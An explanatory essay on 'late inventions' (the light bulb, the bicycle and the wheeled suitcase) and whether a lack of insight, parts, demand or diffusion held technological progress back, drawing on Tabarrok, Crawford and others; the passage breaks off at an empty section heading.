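# Late inventions and whether intelligence limits technological progress

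## What does it mean for an invention to be late, and for intelligence to be the limit?

A late invention is one that appears long after people could have built it. The usual example is the wheeled suitcase, which is only about 50 years old even though wheels have existed for more than 5,000 years.

Economists and historians of technology collect such cases because they bear on the question of what holds technological progress back. More thinking would have produced the wheeled suitcase, and much else, sooner if the missing thing was a bright idea, but it might have changed little if what was missing was a better part or a willing buyer. The question now has practical importance because AI systems supply thinking cheaply, and people who forecast how those systems will affect innovation cite the same cases to support opposite conclusions.

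The economist Alex Tabarrok gave the subject much of its vocabulary in a short blog post, Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010). Some ideas are ahead of their time, such as Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, the analytical engine, and Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, which nobody then alive could have built. Several people often reach ideas of their time at once, as happened with calculus, the telephone and colour photography. Tabarrok was more interested in ideas behind their time, which people could have had much earlier but did not. His examples were mostly methods. Adam Smith could have run economic experiments, but the field took off only in the 1960s. A student of Aristotle could have invented the randomised trial. Tabarrok also suggested that such ideas might stay hidden because anyone who proposes one has to explain why nobody has done it before if it is so good,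 a question that other new ideas do not face.

He returned to the subject in May 2026, in *Ideas Behind Their Time: Part Two*, and by then fewer inventions counted as late. Some of the famous cases turned out to need precursors that earlier writers had missed. The writer Brian Potter had also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Most could not have, but a few were still well behind their time, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete.

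### Putting a date on it

An invention's feasible date is the earliest that someone could have built a working version with the knowledge, parts and materials then available. Its waiting time is the number of years between that date and the actual invention, and measures how late the invention was. Tabarrok's example is the aeroplane. Engines with enough power for their weight arrived around 1880, which puts the feasible date in the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, so the waiting time was about fifteen years.

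A prerequisite is a part, material, process or scientific finding without which an invention cannot work, as the light engine was for the aeroplane. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a map of more than 1,550 technologies, nearly all of which descend from earlier versions, components or other prerequisites. Many prerequisites are easy to overlook, even those of the wheel. In Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the anthropologist David Anthony explains that the hard part was joining a rolling cylinder to a platform that stays still, not thinking of the cylinder. The axle ends and the holes in the wheels have to be almost perfectly round and smooth, and the fit has to be snug yet loose enough to turn. Carving them this precisely required metal chisels and gouges. Cast copper ones became common in the Near East only after about 4000 BC, and the wheel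 followed around 3500 BC.

The feasible date also depends on what one counts as the invention, as the electric light bulb shows. Experimenters had been trying to make incandescent lamps since 1820, mostly with spirals of platinum wire, according to American Heritage's *Edison and His Team Create the Light Bulb* (2026). In 1840 William Grove lit the auditorium of the Royal Institution in London with platinum lamps, but the battery power was ruinously expensive. In the 1870s about two hundred graphite lamps lit a dockyard in St Petersburg, each lasting about twelve hours.

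Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, which draws on Thomas Edison's laboratory records, explains why such lamps kept failing. Platinum melted. Carbon could stand the heat but burned up, because nobody could keep enough air away from it. Edison's team still spent about a year on platinum, and in that time they worked out that a lighting network would be affordable only if each lamp had a high electrical resistance. Large currents need thick, expensive copper wires. Because power is voltage times current, a high-resistance lamp can draw the same power at a higher voltage and a smaller current, through thinner wire.

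In October 1879 Edison's team put a carbonised cotton thread, with a resistance of about a hundred ohms, into the very high vacuum they had developed for their platinum lamps. According to American Heritage, it glowed for about fourteen and a half hours. The laboratory's records don't support the popular story that it lasted forty. Within weeks the team had a lamp that was cheap and steady enough to sell.

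That made it a practical version rather than a demonstration, meaning it was good, cheap and reliable enough for people to use. If "light bulb" means any wire glowing under glass, the invention dates from 1840 or before and was hardly late. If it means the practical version, the invention dates from 1879, but it only became feasible when air pumps were good enough to protect carbon. Comparing the feasible date of the demonstration with the actual date of the practical version gives a false delay of forty or even sixty years. The idea of a carbon filament was certainly not missing, since Joseph Swan had patented one in England in 1860. The Science Museum Group's *Edison's electric carbon filament lamp* records that Swan also reached a practical lamp in the late 1870s, independently of Edison. Better pumps explain two successes so close together better than one man's cleverness does.

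### Four things that can be missing

Insight means thinking of the solution, or noticing that there is a problem to solve, when all the prerequisites exist. It was probably the limit if somebody succeeded with old parts and found ready buyers, and could have found them long before. The flying shuttle of 1733, a device for faster weaving, is a good candidate. It is on a running list of late inventions kept by Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology at The Roots of Progress. The historian Anton Howes looked for a technological, economic, legal or social barrier to an earlier shuttle and found none.

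A lack of materials or parts looks different because it leads to repeated failures. People have the idea, and sometimes try it, but are stuck for the same reason until a new part or material solves the problem. IEEE Spectrum's *Slow Cycling* (2017) recounts that John Barber patented a correct outline of the gas turbine in 1791, but inventors at the time had no suitable steels and no way to generate the necessary pressure. The first working turbines ran in the late 1930s.

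When demand is the limit, a working device exists but few people adopt it. Crawford's example is the movable type that Korean printers used before Gutenberg. Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024) makes a similar case about luggage, since inventors were already patenting wheels for trunks in the nineteenth century.

Diffusion, the spread of an invention from its first use to common use, can take longer than all the steps before it. When diffusion is slow, there is a long gap between the first paying customers and the ordinary ones. Crawford points out in *Big tech transitions are slow* (The Roots of Progress, 2024) that Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but farmers still ploughed with horses two hundred years later.

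The bottleneck was whichever of these inputs would have sped up the invention most if there had been more of it. It is often hard to tell which one that was. A weak market discourages tinkering, so a lack of demand can look like a lack of ideas. Inventions that nobody bought also seldom get into the history books, so a lack of recorded attempts is poor evidence that nobody tried.

### What would count as evidence

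In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, Crawford describes two gates that every invention has to pass. The gate of technical possibility covers scientific foundations, components, materials and manufacturing techniques. The market gate opens when someone can make the invention at a price that somebody will pay. Crawford measures the wait from when both gates are open, whereas the feasible date depends on technical possibility alone. If a workshop could have made a wheeled bag in 1900 but no traveller wanted one, the bag has a long waiting time measured from the feasible date and none by Crawford's measure. Some of the disagreement over whether inventions are ever late is about which starting date to use.

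Even when both conditions are met, Crawford expects a wait, because somebody has to get the idea, get free of other projects, find money and work through the failures. He is not surprised by a gap of a decade or more between a key component and a product on sale, or by two or three decades after a scientific discovery. He allows several decades for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and centuries for earlier periods. These are rules of thumb that he did not estimate from data. They treat invention as a random process, in which the chance per year that someone makes a feasible invention (its arrival rate) rises with the size of the market and the number of people equipped to try. A long gap is therefore more telling where the reward was large and obvious, so the delay of the cotton gin should be more puzzling than that of the wheeled suitcase.

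His other essay on the subject, *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, is about what it takes to show that something could not have been invented earlier. Its model case is the electronic computer. There was a strong motive to build one, especially for the armed forces in the Second World War. Engineers had already built working machines that the press had covered, such as IBM's Harvard Mark I, which calculated with electromagnetic relays. Crawford thinks it was probably not much faster than a person with a mechanical calculator. ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes instead, and was about 600 times faster than the Mark I at division and over 2,000 times faster at multiplication. The evidence therefore includes a motive, a record of earlier attempts, a measurable shortfall in those attempts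 and a component that fixed it. Crawford concludes that no practical computer could have existed before the vacuum-tube amplifier of 1907.

That sets only the earliest possible date. Crawford is unsure what explains the 38 years between 1907 and 1945. The early tubes may have been too unreliable for a machine with thousands of them, or the engineering may have been ready and only the insight missing. A failed attempt with the early tubes would help to decide between these explanations, but he does not know of one. So even in his best example, it is unclear how much of the delay was due to a missing idea.

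Showing that an invention *could* have come earlier is harder still, because it requires checking every part, material and manufacturing process, as well as cost and reliability. A single oversight can invalidate the argument. Crawford once described the bicycle's wooden forerunner as made of ancient materials, until Nick Szabo told him that it reportedly ran on brass bearings. For a time he was also surprised that navies did not signal with flags until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and the military need was plain. Then Howes showed that nobody could make out the flags at a distance until ships carried telescopes, which explained most of the delay. Any list of late inventions probably includes a few whose requirements nobody has examined carefully enough.

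### Three meanings of intelligence

Suppose a case survives this treatment, and insight really was what was missing. It still does not follow that people were not clever enough.

"Intelligence" can refer to the ability of the best minds, the number of minds at work, or the attention anyone gives to a particular problem. Katja Grace's *Why everything might have taken so long* lists explanations of all three kinds for the slowness of early human invention. People fifty thousand years ago may have had less capable brains, or lacked concepts as basic as abstraction. There were also so few of them that humans may have done less thinking in total between 50,000 and 28,000 years ago than in the last hundred years. Attention matters because posing the question is a large part of the work, and someone who has never seen rope does not notice that it would be useful.

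An invention can be late for lack of ability, people or attention, and we can tell which by asking what would have brought it sooner. If ability was lacking, we should find capable people working on the problem and failing until somebody exceptional arrives. If there were too few people, a larger population would have solved the problem sooner with no change in anyone's talent. If attention was lacking, the first competent person to take the problem seriously solves it. Putting wheels on a suitcase, for example, did not require a genius. A delay caused by lack of attention is very weak evidence about what an abler mind could do with a problem that people have been working on for decades.

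AI could add to any of the three. Thousands of copies of a model no cleverer than a good engineer would add numbers, and they would also add attention if somebody pointed them at dull and neglected problems. Whether that helps depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done when people or machines apply more or better thinking to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used a similar phrase, "marginal returns to intelligence". He expects physical reality, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some problems and social constraints to hold AI back, as Crawford relates in The Roots of Progress.

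### Rival conclusions

Some people conclude from late inventions that intelligence was never scarce and that more of it will add little, since millions of intelligent travellers carried their bags by hand. The essay *Against intelligence* argues similarly that intelligence, as people commonly think of it, may not be critical to learning about the physical world or changing it. Part of its evidence is that internet companies hire most of the strong thinkers, while universities and firms that study the physical world seem to care less about raw intelligence. A reader replied that salaries reflect how much revenue a little more talent adds to a firm, and that universities can pay less because plenty of able people want the jobs anyway. That seems right, and it leaves the job-market argument weak.

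The economist Carl Benedikt Frey has better evidence for a related view in the Taipei Times (2026). Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to Henry Ford's factories because the know-how they needed was in the routines, tooling and daily problem-solving on the shop floor, not in any blueprint. Similarly, a treatment that AI helps to discover still has to get through clinical trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. But Frey's examples concern what happens after someone has the idea, so they provide little evidence about inventions for which the idea was missing. The suitcase argument also has a gap, because clever people may have been plentiful but all looking elsewhere, in which case more attention would have helped a good deal.

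Barry Nalebuff and Ian Ayres draw the opposite conclusion from the same cases. In a passage from their book *Why Not?*, reproduced by Econlib (2011), they list rolling luggage, one-way tolls, prewashed lettuce, frozen chopped onions and inflation-indexed government bonds, and say that "plenty more great ideas like these" remain to be found. If so, a tireless searcher would find many of them, and more intelligence would add much. But the list consists of successes picked in hindsight. It leaves out the ideas that looked just as good beforehand and failed, and it doesn't show how many good ones remain or how much they would matter.

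Matt Ridley doubts that there was much delay to explain. In *Innovation as an evolutionary process*, he writes that brilliant inventions are very unlikely to be waiting undiscovered while millions of entrepreneurs compete to innovate. The can opener came only in the 1850s, decades after the can, but a Napoleonic soldier who already carried a decent bayonet had little use for one. On this view, an invention arrives at about the time its prerequisites and market exist, and extra cleverness cannot speed it up much. Crawford goes nearly as far in The Roots of Progress, where he says he cannot immediately think of a gap his model leaves unexplained. One of his readers objected that a model with room for social and cultural restrictions is hard to prove wrong because it can explain any delay. The stethoscope and general anaesthesia are also awkward for the model, if they were as late as Potter's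 survey suggests. Crawford's first widely read essay asked why the world had waited so long for the bicycle, but he no longer finds the wait surprising.

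## Why did the bicycle arrive only in the nineteenth century?

The bicycle arrived in two stages. In 1817 the German baron Karl von Drais rode a wooden machine with two wheels in line, pushing himself along with his feet. In 1885 two British inventors began to sell a chain-driven model that most people could ride. The first machine probably came late largely because nobody had thought of it. The second needed parts that workshops had only recently learned to make well and cheaply.

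### Four centuries of carriages

People wanted a vehicle that ran on muscle power long before they had a bicycle. In the early 1400s the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a four-wheeled carriage whose driver pulled on a loop of rope to turn the wheels through gears. Crawford (2019), who traces the later attempts, could not tell whether Fontana tried to build it. In 1696 the French mathematician Jacques Ozanam posed the problem of a carriage that needed no horses and printed another inventor's solution, in which one person steered while a second stepped up and down on treadles. Builders finished some muscle-powered carriages. One reached six miles an hour in 1774, according to a London journal, and the future balloonist Jean-Pierre Blanchard drove another about a dozen miles from Paris to Versailles.

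Few people had any use for human-powered vehicles. The historian Hans-Erhard Lessing, in *What Led to the Invention of the Early Bicycle?*, names two exceptions: wheelchairs and small carriages for castle gardens, whose owners presumably wanted to keep horse dung off the gravel. He argues that the upper classes did not want to be seen labouring on public roads.

Drais began with a carriage too. He was a civil servant on paid leave, and in 1813 he showed the Grand Duke of Baden a four-wheeled wagon with a treadmill on its back axle. It went about four miles an hour, and on steep hills the driver could hitch up a horse. Two experts reported that people would travel better on foot. In his second wagon, from 1816, a passenger turned the rear axle by treading on cranks. A few years later, an English writer remembered it as heavy, complicated and expensive, and said it needed two servants to work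 it.

### Two wheels in line

Drais's next machine, which he called the *Laufmaschine* (running machine), weighed less than fifty pounds and carried one person. According to Lessing in Cycling UK's *The First Bicycle* (2017), Drais rode it out of Mannheim on 12 June 1817 and covered eight miles in less than an hour. He sat between two wheels about the size of modern bicycle wheels, steered with the front one and pushed off the ground with his feet.

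Crawford thinks the decisive step was to give up on a mechanical carriage and build something more like a mechanical horse. He finds it odd that inventors copied the horse and carriage for four hundred years but never the horse and rider. Some of his readers suggested that nobody expected a two-wheeler to stay upright. He was not convinced, since people had learned to balance in canoes and on horses.

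The comparison with canoes and horses is weaker than it seems, because a canoe floats and a horse stands up by itself, whereas a bicycle falls over unless it is moving and the rider keeps steering towards the side on which it leans. Builders could not have learned this from a stationary model. The Hoppa, a vehicle that appeared briefly in Paris in 1771, suggests how little they trusted balance. It was a horse-drawn cabriolet on a single wheel, and its maker added skids at the sides even though the wheel was as wide as a roller.

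Skating was probably the closest thing in ordinary life to riding a bicycle, because a skater glides balanced on one narrow blade. Drais was a skater, and he wrote in a newspaper advertisement that he took the idea from skating. He left no diary, so any other sources of the idea are guesswork. Lessing thinks he must have seen an article on Chinese wheelbarrows, which carry their whole load above one central wheel, in the magazine that later published his second wagon. Lessing also notes that a treadmill like the one of 1813 is easiest to work when it is nearly as large as the driving wheels, but then the passenger's feet travel about as far as the wagon does, so the passenger might as well push on the road.

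Drais's machine was less crude than it looks, which matters when judging how much sooner somebody could have built it. The hubs turned in brass bushings, smooth metal sleeves with openings for oil. Crawford's 2019 essay mentions only wood and iron tyres. Drais also fitted a rear brake, and he placed the front wheel so that it touched the ground slightly behind its steering axis and straightened itself like a castor.

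The brake and the self-straightening wheel were not essential, though. The London coachmaker Denis Johnson left both out of his copies, and people still rode them, with some unpleasant collisions. The work did not require a rare craftsman either. A Mannheim cartwright built the original, and artisans across the German states copied it, five of them in Dresden alone. The bushings needed a smooth, well-fitted axle, but Europe had clockmakers by the 1300s and watchmakers by the 1500s, so such an axle could probably have been made much earlier, though it would have been expensive. A replica made with the tools of 1500 would be better evidence than this argument.

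If materials had been the obstacle, there should also be failed two-wheelers from before Drais, but neither Crawford nor Lessing reports any. Although failures often leave no record, historians know of several failed four-wheelers from the same centuries, and it would be strange if only the records of failed two-wheelers had been lost.

### Why pedals led to a giant wheel

The running machine was fashionable in 1818 and 1819, then faded. Riders used footpaths and parks, pedestrians objected, and authorities in cities from London to Calcutta imposed fines and bans. Almost nothing lasting followed for more than forty years. Scientific American (1973) credits the Scottish blacksmith Kirkpatrick Macmillan with a treadle-driven two-wheeler in 1839, but according to *Two Wheels Good* in the London Review of Books, the historian David Herlihy has shown the Scottish claim to be extremely unreliable.

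Pedals had appeared in France by the 1860s, though it is unclear who thought of them. Pierre Lallement, who made prams in Nancy, took out an American patent in 1866. Pierre Michaux's workshop in Paris was making pedalled machines by 1867 with two brothers named Olivier. One of the brothers later credited the idea to an unknown workman.

Cranks were not the missing part. Drais had used them on his wagon of 1816, a year before he built a two-wheeler without any. One reason for the long gap may be that pedals fixed directly to a wheel do little for speed. Each turn of the pedals turns the wheel once, so the machine advances by the wheel's circumference. With a chain, the rear wheel turns several times for each turn of the pedals, and the number of times is the gear ratio:

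distance per pedal turn = π × wheel diameter × gear ratio

The table applies this to a wheel of roughly modern size, the largest of the later high wheels, and a chain with a ratio of three, which Crawford gives as typical today. The speeds are for seventy pedal turns a minute, which engineerguy calls ideal.

| Drive | Wheel diameter | Gear ratio | Distance per pedal turn | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
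| Pedals on a small wheel | 0.7 m | 1 | 2.2 m | 9 km/h |
| Pedals on a high wheel | 1.5 m | 1 | 4.7 m | 20 km/h |
| Chain to a small wheel | 0.7 m | 3 | 6.6 m | 28 km/h |

Drais averaged about 13 km/h by pushing off the ground with his feet. If he had put pedals on the same front wheel, he would have had to turn them about a hundred times a minute to go as fast.

Without gearing, a bicycle could go further per turn of the pedals only if it had a larger wheel, so around 1870 makers began building the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. The rider sat astride the front wheel, so its radius could not be much longer than the rider's leg, and the largest wheels were about a metre and a half across. Lessing calculates that a direct drive would need a 2.1-metre wheel to go as far per pedal turn as a modern gear, which is too large for any rider's legs.

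Even the high-wheeler depended on new parts. Princeton University's *A Brief History of Human Powered Transportation* notes that the running machine's spokes were in compression. They held the hub up from below, so they had to be thick enough not to buckle. The high-wheeler's wire spokes could be thin because they worked in tension, with the hub hanging from the top of the rim. A wooden wheel as tall as a rider's shoulder would have been very heavy. Makers were also using metal frames and solid rubber tyres by then.

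The English industry grew out of a factory that already made small metal mechanisms. In 1868 the Paris agent of the Coventry Sewing Machine Company brought home one of Michaux's velocipedes, and the works manager, James Starley, saw that the firm could manufacture bicycles. The firm soon renamed itself the Coventry Machinists' Company.

### The chain and the air-filled tyre

High-wheelers were fast but dangerous, since a sudden stop threw the rider over the front. From the 1870s inventors tried to separate the pedals from the wheel, in at least one case with treadles and levers. The first of these designs to sell well was the Rover of 1885, from John Kemp Starley and William Sutton. It had two wheels of equal size, a steel-tube frame, and a chain from the pedals to the back wheel.

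Gearing was an old idea, and Fontana's carriage already used it. But a bicycle chain must be light and have closely matched links, because uneven links make it ride up on the teeth, wear quickly and slip. Crawford thinks it plausible that only advanced metalworking could supply such chains at an acceptable price, and that belts or levers would not have been adequate substitutes. He says he cannot fully separate the designs that new materials made possible from those that nobody had thought of.

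According to The Public Domain Review, the American manufacturer R. P. Scott travelled to Coventry to commission a chain-driven two-wheeler of his own, and was frustrated to find that it almost exactly matched the newly unveiled Rover. If the safety bicycle had required one exceptional mind, Scott would probably not have arrived at it too.

The small wheels jolted over bumps that a large wheel rolled across. John Dunlop's air-filled tyre of 1888 cushioned the ride and removed the high-wheeler's last advantage. Vulcanised rubber dates from 1839, almost fifty years earlier, so the tyre may have been somewhat late too.

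IEEE Spectrum attributes the whole delay partly to a failure of imagination. It notes that locomotives, which were mechanically far more complex, were running by 1829, more than half a century before the Rover. But complexity is the wrong comparison, because a bicycle has to be light enough for one person to power and cheap enough for one person to buy. A locomotive's engine moved its weight, and a railway company could pay skilled men to fit each heavy part by hand.

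A better objection is that demand for bicycles helped bring about the parts they needed. An average bicycle has about a thousand pieces, according to engineerguy, and the demand for them led to new methods of making metal components and to a bearing industry that also supplied other machines. If so, the parts came late partly because few people had wanted them in quantity, and an earlier craze for two-wheelers might have produced them sooner. It is hard to say how much sooner, because light steel tube and cheap precision machining also depended on progress in other trades.

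### Roads, horses, harvests and customers

Bad roads are the most popular of several other explanations that fit only part of this history. Drais chose one of the best roads in Baden for his first ride, and he had admitted in a note on his 1816 wagon that bad roads and hills exhausted the driver. Crawford still rejects roads as the main explanation. People can ride on dirt, and roads improved only after bicycles were common, partly because cyclists demanded it. Rough roads were also a reason to use fewer wheels, since Drais found that his three- and four-wheeled running machines handled ordinary roads worse than the two-wheeler. But bad roads may well have shortened the craze of 1818 by tempting riders onto the footpaths.

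The availability of horses is a weaker explanation for the delay. A bicycle cost less than a horse and needed no feed, and inventors had been trying to do without horses since at least Ozanam's time.

The food crisis of 1816, which followed the eruption of the Tambora volcano in 1815, is a more likely explanation because it came just before Drais's ride. Lessing believes that a shortage of horses was the motive. Drais took up land transport in 1812, the year of the first of several failed harvests. Armies were marching through Baden, and hungry people slaughtered horses they could no longer feed. Drais never gave this reason in print, and Lessing attributes this to censorship of any news about hunger. But the Comte de Ségur, a diplomat, wrote in a Paris newspaper that the machines were meant to replace horses and lower the price of oats.

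The dates fit Drais's own work fairly well, although his first wagon came before the eruption, so the eruption cannot have prompted him to start. They don't fit the demand for his machine, because harvests were good again from 1817 and the craze came in the next two years, among noblemen, students and London dandies. That looks more like a fashion than a substitute for horses. Expensive oats may explain why Drais wanted a new vehicle, but not why it had two wheels, since his first two vehicles for the same purpose had four.

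The first machines did not depend on a middle class with money and leisure. Princes and noblemen bought them, and could easily afford the eleven guilders for a licence badge as well. A wide market mattered more by the 1880s, when makers had to spread the cost of specialised tools over many sales.

### Why Crawford changed his mind

Crawford's 2019 essay ended by considering wealth and culture as explanations. He suggested that a society needs some surplus before anyone can spend time on invention or buy the results, and that Drais, a baron with an easy job, was typical of the period. He also agreed with Anton Howes and the historian Joel Mokyr that people do not innovate by nature, and that it often does not occur to them. Neither suggestion easily explains the date. Europe had idle noblemen long before 1817, and the men who built pedal carriages in the eighteenth century had already thought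 of inventing.

He moved away from this view after studying the threshing machine, which knocks grain out of its husks and also looks simple enough to have been invented centuries earlier. According to The Roots of Progress' *Why did we wait so long for the threshing machine?*, an English patent mentioned one in 1636, and inventors worked on it seriously from the 1730s. Their machines broke or bruised the grain, and one model tore itself apart within minutes. Inventors often sold only plans or loose parts and left the building to village carpenters, who could not make gears and drums accurately enough to last. Around 1800, a single workman named Stevenson had reportedly built almost all the threshing machines in England. Reliable machines spread as well-equipped engine shops took over the work and, later, as railways carried them to distant farms.

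This persuaded Crawford that manufacturing had probably mattered more for the bicycle, too, than he had realised. He shifted "a bit more towards infrastructure", by which he means factories, transport and newspapers to advertise in, but still thought that a belief in progress had played some part. He later extended the argument to late inventions in general in *Why progress was so slow, for so long*. A medieval inventor would have had no machine tools, and wood is too soft for precise parts. He would also have had no postal service to bring in orders and no investors to pay for a factory.

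The argument applies well to the Rover, which needed accurate parts and a large market, but poorly to the running machine. People had the idea of mechanical threshing 150 years before anyone made it work, and they failed repeatedly in between. There is no record of anyone having the idea of a two-wheeler before the first man to try it, and he rode eight miles.

### How late was it?

The running machine may have been centuries late. A cartwright could build it, its most demanding parts were brass sleeves and polished axles, and a few rich buyers were enough. Inventing it did not take exceptional learning either, since Drais had spent only three terms at university. Able inventors had worked on human-powered vehicles for four hundred years, but they had taken the carriage as their model, and more effort of that kind would probably have produced only more carriages. It is unclear how well a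 cheaper or cruder version would have run in 1500, or whether anyone would have wanted one on the roads of the time.

The useful bicycle was hardly late. The delay in adding pedals is the hardest to explain, because someone could have fitted them in 1820, but they offered little on a small wheel and the authorities had just driven two-wheelers off the paths. After pedals caught on in the 1860s, makers adopted wire spokes and solid rubber tyres within a few years, a workable chain drive within about twenty years, and the air-filled tyre three years after that.

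## Why did suitcases get wheels only in the 1970s?

Suitcases had wheels well before the 1970s, but hardly anyone bought them. The first design to sell in large numbers went on sale in 1970, and the upright case that many travellers now pull came in 1987. Neither needed a part as hard to make as a bicycle chain, which may be why writers so often cite the wheeled suitcase as an obvious idea that people failed to notice.

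### Sadow's strap and Plath's handle

Bernard Sadow was an executive at a Massachusetts luggage company. As Collier tells it in *When Did Suitcases Get Wheels?*, he was going through customs in Puerto Rico on the way home from a family holiday, with two tightly packed 27-inch cases and no porter. He saw a man moving a machine on a wheeled platform and told his wife that luggage needed wheels. He made a prototype from furniture casters and a strap. The New York department stores, including Macy's, turned him down until a Macy's vice president overruled the store's buyer. Macy's began selling the cases in October 1970.

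Sadow had applied for a patent that February, and he received US patent 3,653,474 in April 1972. The main claim of the patent, titled *Rolling luggage* on Google Patents, covers only a suitcase with rollers on the bottom and a detachable strap that fastens to a loop at one end. The earlier patents it lists include a luggage attachment from 1946 and a luggage roller from 1962, so wheels as such were not new. Rival manufacturers later got the patent overturned in court, according to Business Traveller.

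Robert Plath, a Northwest Airlines pilot, came up with his version in 1987. He stood the case on its short side, put two wheels along the bottom edge and added a telescoping handle. He received US patent 4,995,487, *Wheeled suitcase and luggage support*, in February 1991. In it, he wrote that the strap-pulled cases then on sale were awkward and unbalanced on uneven ground, and too big for an aircraft cabin. His own case measured 22½ by 14½ by 8 inches and fitted in the overhead compartment. The patent's main claim is based on how the handle locks. An off-centre nylon disc at the foot of each rod wedges the rod against its tube, so the handle stays wherever the user leaves it.

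### Why tilting works better than towing

Sadow's case rolled on its long, narrow edge, the same way up as when people carried it. The traveller towed it lengthwise by a strap, which could not push the case, steer it or stop it from running into the owner's heels on a slope. *Luggage with pull handle*, a patent by Carpenter, Schmitt and colleagues for the luggage maker American Tourister, reports that, as a result, the case wanders if the casters are stiff, corners badly and falls over when the owner walks fast, and that an owner in a queue cannot stand beside it and inch it forward.

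A wheeled suitcase pulled by a strap falls over because it is tall and narrow. If the case is 18 inches high and its two rows of wheels are 6 inches apart, its centre of mass is about 9 inches up and only 3 inches inside either row. A sideways push at that height equal to a third of the case's weight tips it over, and a slack strap can't hold it up.

Plath's wheels turn on fixed axles, so they do not swivel out of line, and the stiff handle lets the owner's hand steer the case and keep it from rolling over. The price is that the hand carries some of the weight. If the wheels and handle are both at the back of an evenly packed case, balancing the turning forces about the wheels gives:

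share of weight on the hand = (½h sin θ − ½d cos θ) ÷ (L sin θ)

Here h is the height of the case, d its depth, θ its lean from the vertical and L the distance from the wheels to the hand. Plath suggested a lean of about 30 degrees. With his dimensions, and a hand 38 inches from the wheels, the hand carries about 11 per cent of the weight, so a ten-kilogram bag feels like little more than one kilogram. The load is this small because the case would balance by itself at about 20 degrees. At 45 degrees the hand carries nearly a fifth of the weight.

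Carpenter and colleagues disliked having to bear any weight. Their design had a stiff handle that pivoted forward and large wheels under the middle of the case, so it could roll without tilting. They agreed with Plath that the strap had to be removed.

### Wheels before Sadow

Nineteenth-century inventors tried to make heavy trunks easier to move, and some designed trunks that could be rolled. In 1867, Louis Ransom patented a cylindrical trunk with metal hoops. A curator at Hagley Museum and Library, which owns the patent model, looked for advertisements or surviving examples of such trunks and found none.

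Ordinary luggage then got wheels. The table's sources are Smithsonian magazine's *The History of the Humble Suitcase*, Retrowow's *The first suitcases with wheels*, Collier, and Nebbs's search of old patents, *Why did it take until the 1970s for wheeled luggage to appear*.

| Year | Who | Design | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | An American patentee | Trunk with wheels | Did not catch on |
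| 1921 | Theophilus Hokkanen | Suitcase with two wheels under the middle | No known sales |
| 1925 | Saviour Mastrontonio | Carrier with fixed wheels and an adjustable pulling handle | No known sales |
| 1928 | Anita Willets Burnham | Her own trunk, with pram wheels and a retractable handle | She never patented or sold it |
| 1929 | John Pinheiro | Folding wheels, separate or built in | No known sales |
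| 1945–49 | Barnett Book, Clarence Norlin, Grace and Malcolm McIntyre | Three patents for wheeled cases or suitcase wheels | No known sales |
| 1949 | MacArthur Products | Portable Porter, a clip-on kit of wheels and handle | An airline stewardess demonstrated it at Bloomingdale's in New York |
| 1958 | David Dudley Bloom | Suitcase on a platform with casters and a handle | His employer, a luggage company, turned it down |
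| 1963 | Portable Porter Limited, England | Rol-y-case, with wheels at one corner and a handle at the opposite one | Still on sale in 1968, with little effect on the market |
| 1969 | Arthur Browning | Wheeled luggage | Patent granted in 1971, apparently never used |

The Rol-y-case is the most informative entry because it was a finished product that people could buy for at least five years. Price was not the obstacle, since it cost £4.20 when a Samsonite case cost more than £25, although a case that cheap may not have been very good.

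Nebbs mentions a cynical theory that the big luggage companies bought up the patents to keep wheels off the market. He offers no evidence for it. It also would not explain much, because American patents then lasted seventeen years from grant. Those from the 1920s had expired by 1950, and any manufacturer could then have copied the designs.

### Did people fail to see the obvious?

The economist Robert Shiller uses the wheeled suitcase in *The New Financial Order* and *Narrative Economics* as an example of how long people can overlook an obvious improvement. Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, makes a similar point in *Antifragile*. He had hauled heavy cases through airports for years without asking why they had no wheels, and he thinks people miss simple solutions because they look for complicated ones.

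If that were the reason for the delay, there should have been few attempts before Sadow's, and shops should have welcomed the idea once he showed it to them, but neither was the case. The judgement that Bloom's chairman and the Macy's buyer made about customers was not obviously wrong, though one could say they failed to see the value of the wheeled case in front of them. In Britain, the consumer magazine *Which?* included no wheeled suitcases in its 1974 review, and the retailer Argos began to stock them only in 1978. Retrowow dates their general acceptance to the mid-1980s and suggests that the buyer who said no may have had a point.

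### Porters, airports and men who carried bags

Sadow gave his own explanation in his patent. Porters used to handle the bags and load them close to the street, whereas passengers in the large new terminals often had to carry their own over great distances. The passenger numbers support his explanation. According to Smithsonian magazine, airlines carried 17 million people in 1949 and 172 million in 1969, and a long flight could involve half a mile of walking.

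On this account, wheels should have failed while porters were plentiful and appealed mainly to travellers who did without porters. This fits well with Burnham, who took her family around the world on very little money and wanted to save on porters' tips, and with Sadow, who had his idea when he could not find a porter. But airport growth can explain only the period, not the year, and the Rol-y-case sold poorly when most of that growth had already happened. Literary Review's *Secrets of the Wheelie Suitcase* quotes Matt Ridley's lesson from the suitcase that "you often cannot innovate before the world is ready". This is circular if the only evidence of readiness is that the product finally sold, but the passenger figures provide separate evidence.

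The journalist Katrine Marçal argued in The Guardian and in her book *Mother of Invention* (both 2021) that ideas about men and women delayed wheeled suitcases. People expected a man to carry his own bag and his wife's, and the luggage trade assumed that few women travelled without a man to help. Sadow likewise recalled a "macho feeling" behind the stores' objections. In 1965 a correspondent of The Times thought the Rol-y-case would appeal mainly to women, and the Macy's advertisements always showed women pulling Sadow's case.

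If Marçal is right, wheels should have spread as more women travelled alone. Collier and Hagley's curator both describe an increase in women travelling alone in the 1970s and 1980s, which roughly matches the slow rise in sales. Her account explains the earlier failures less well. Pride could have kept men from buying the Rol-y-case, but it does not explain why so few women bought it. Sadow was also recalling events decades later. Separate sales figures for men and women would be a much better test.

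### Floors, wheels and small markets

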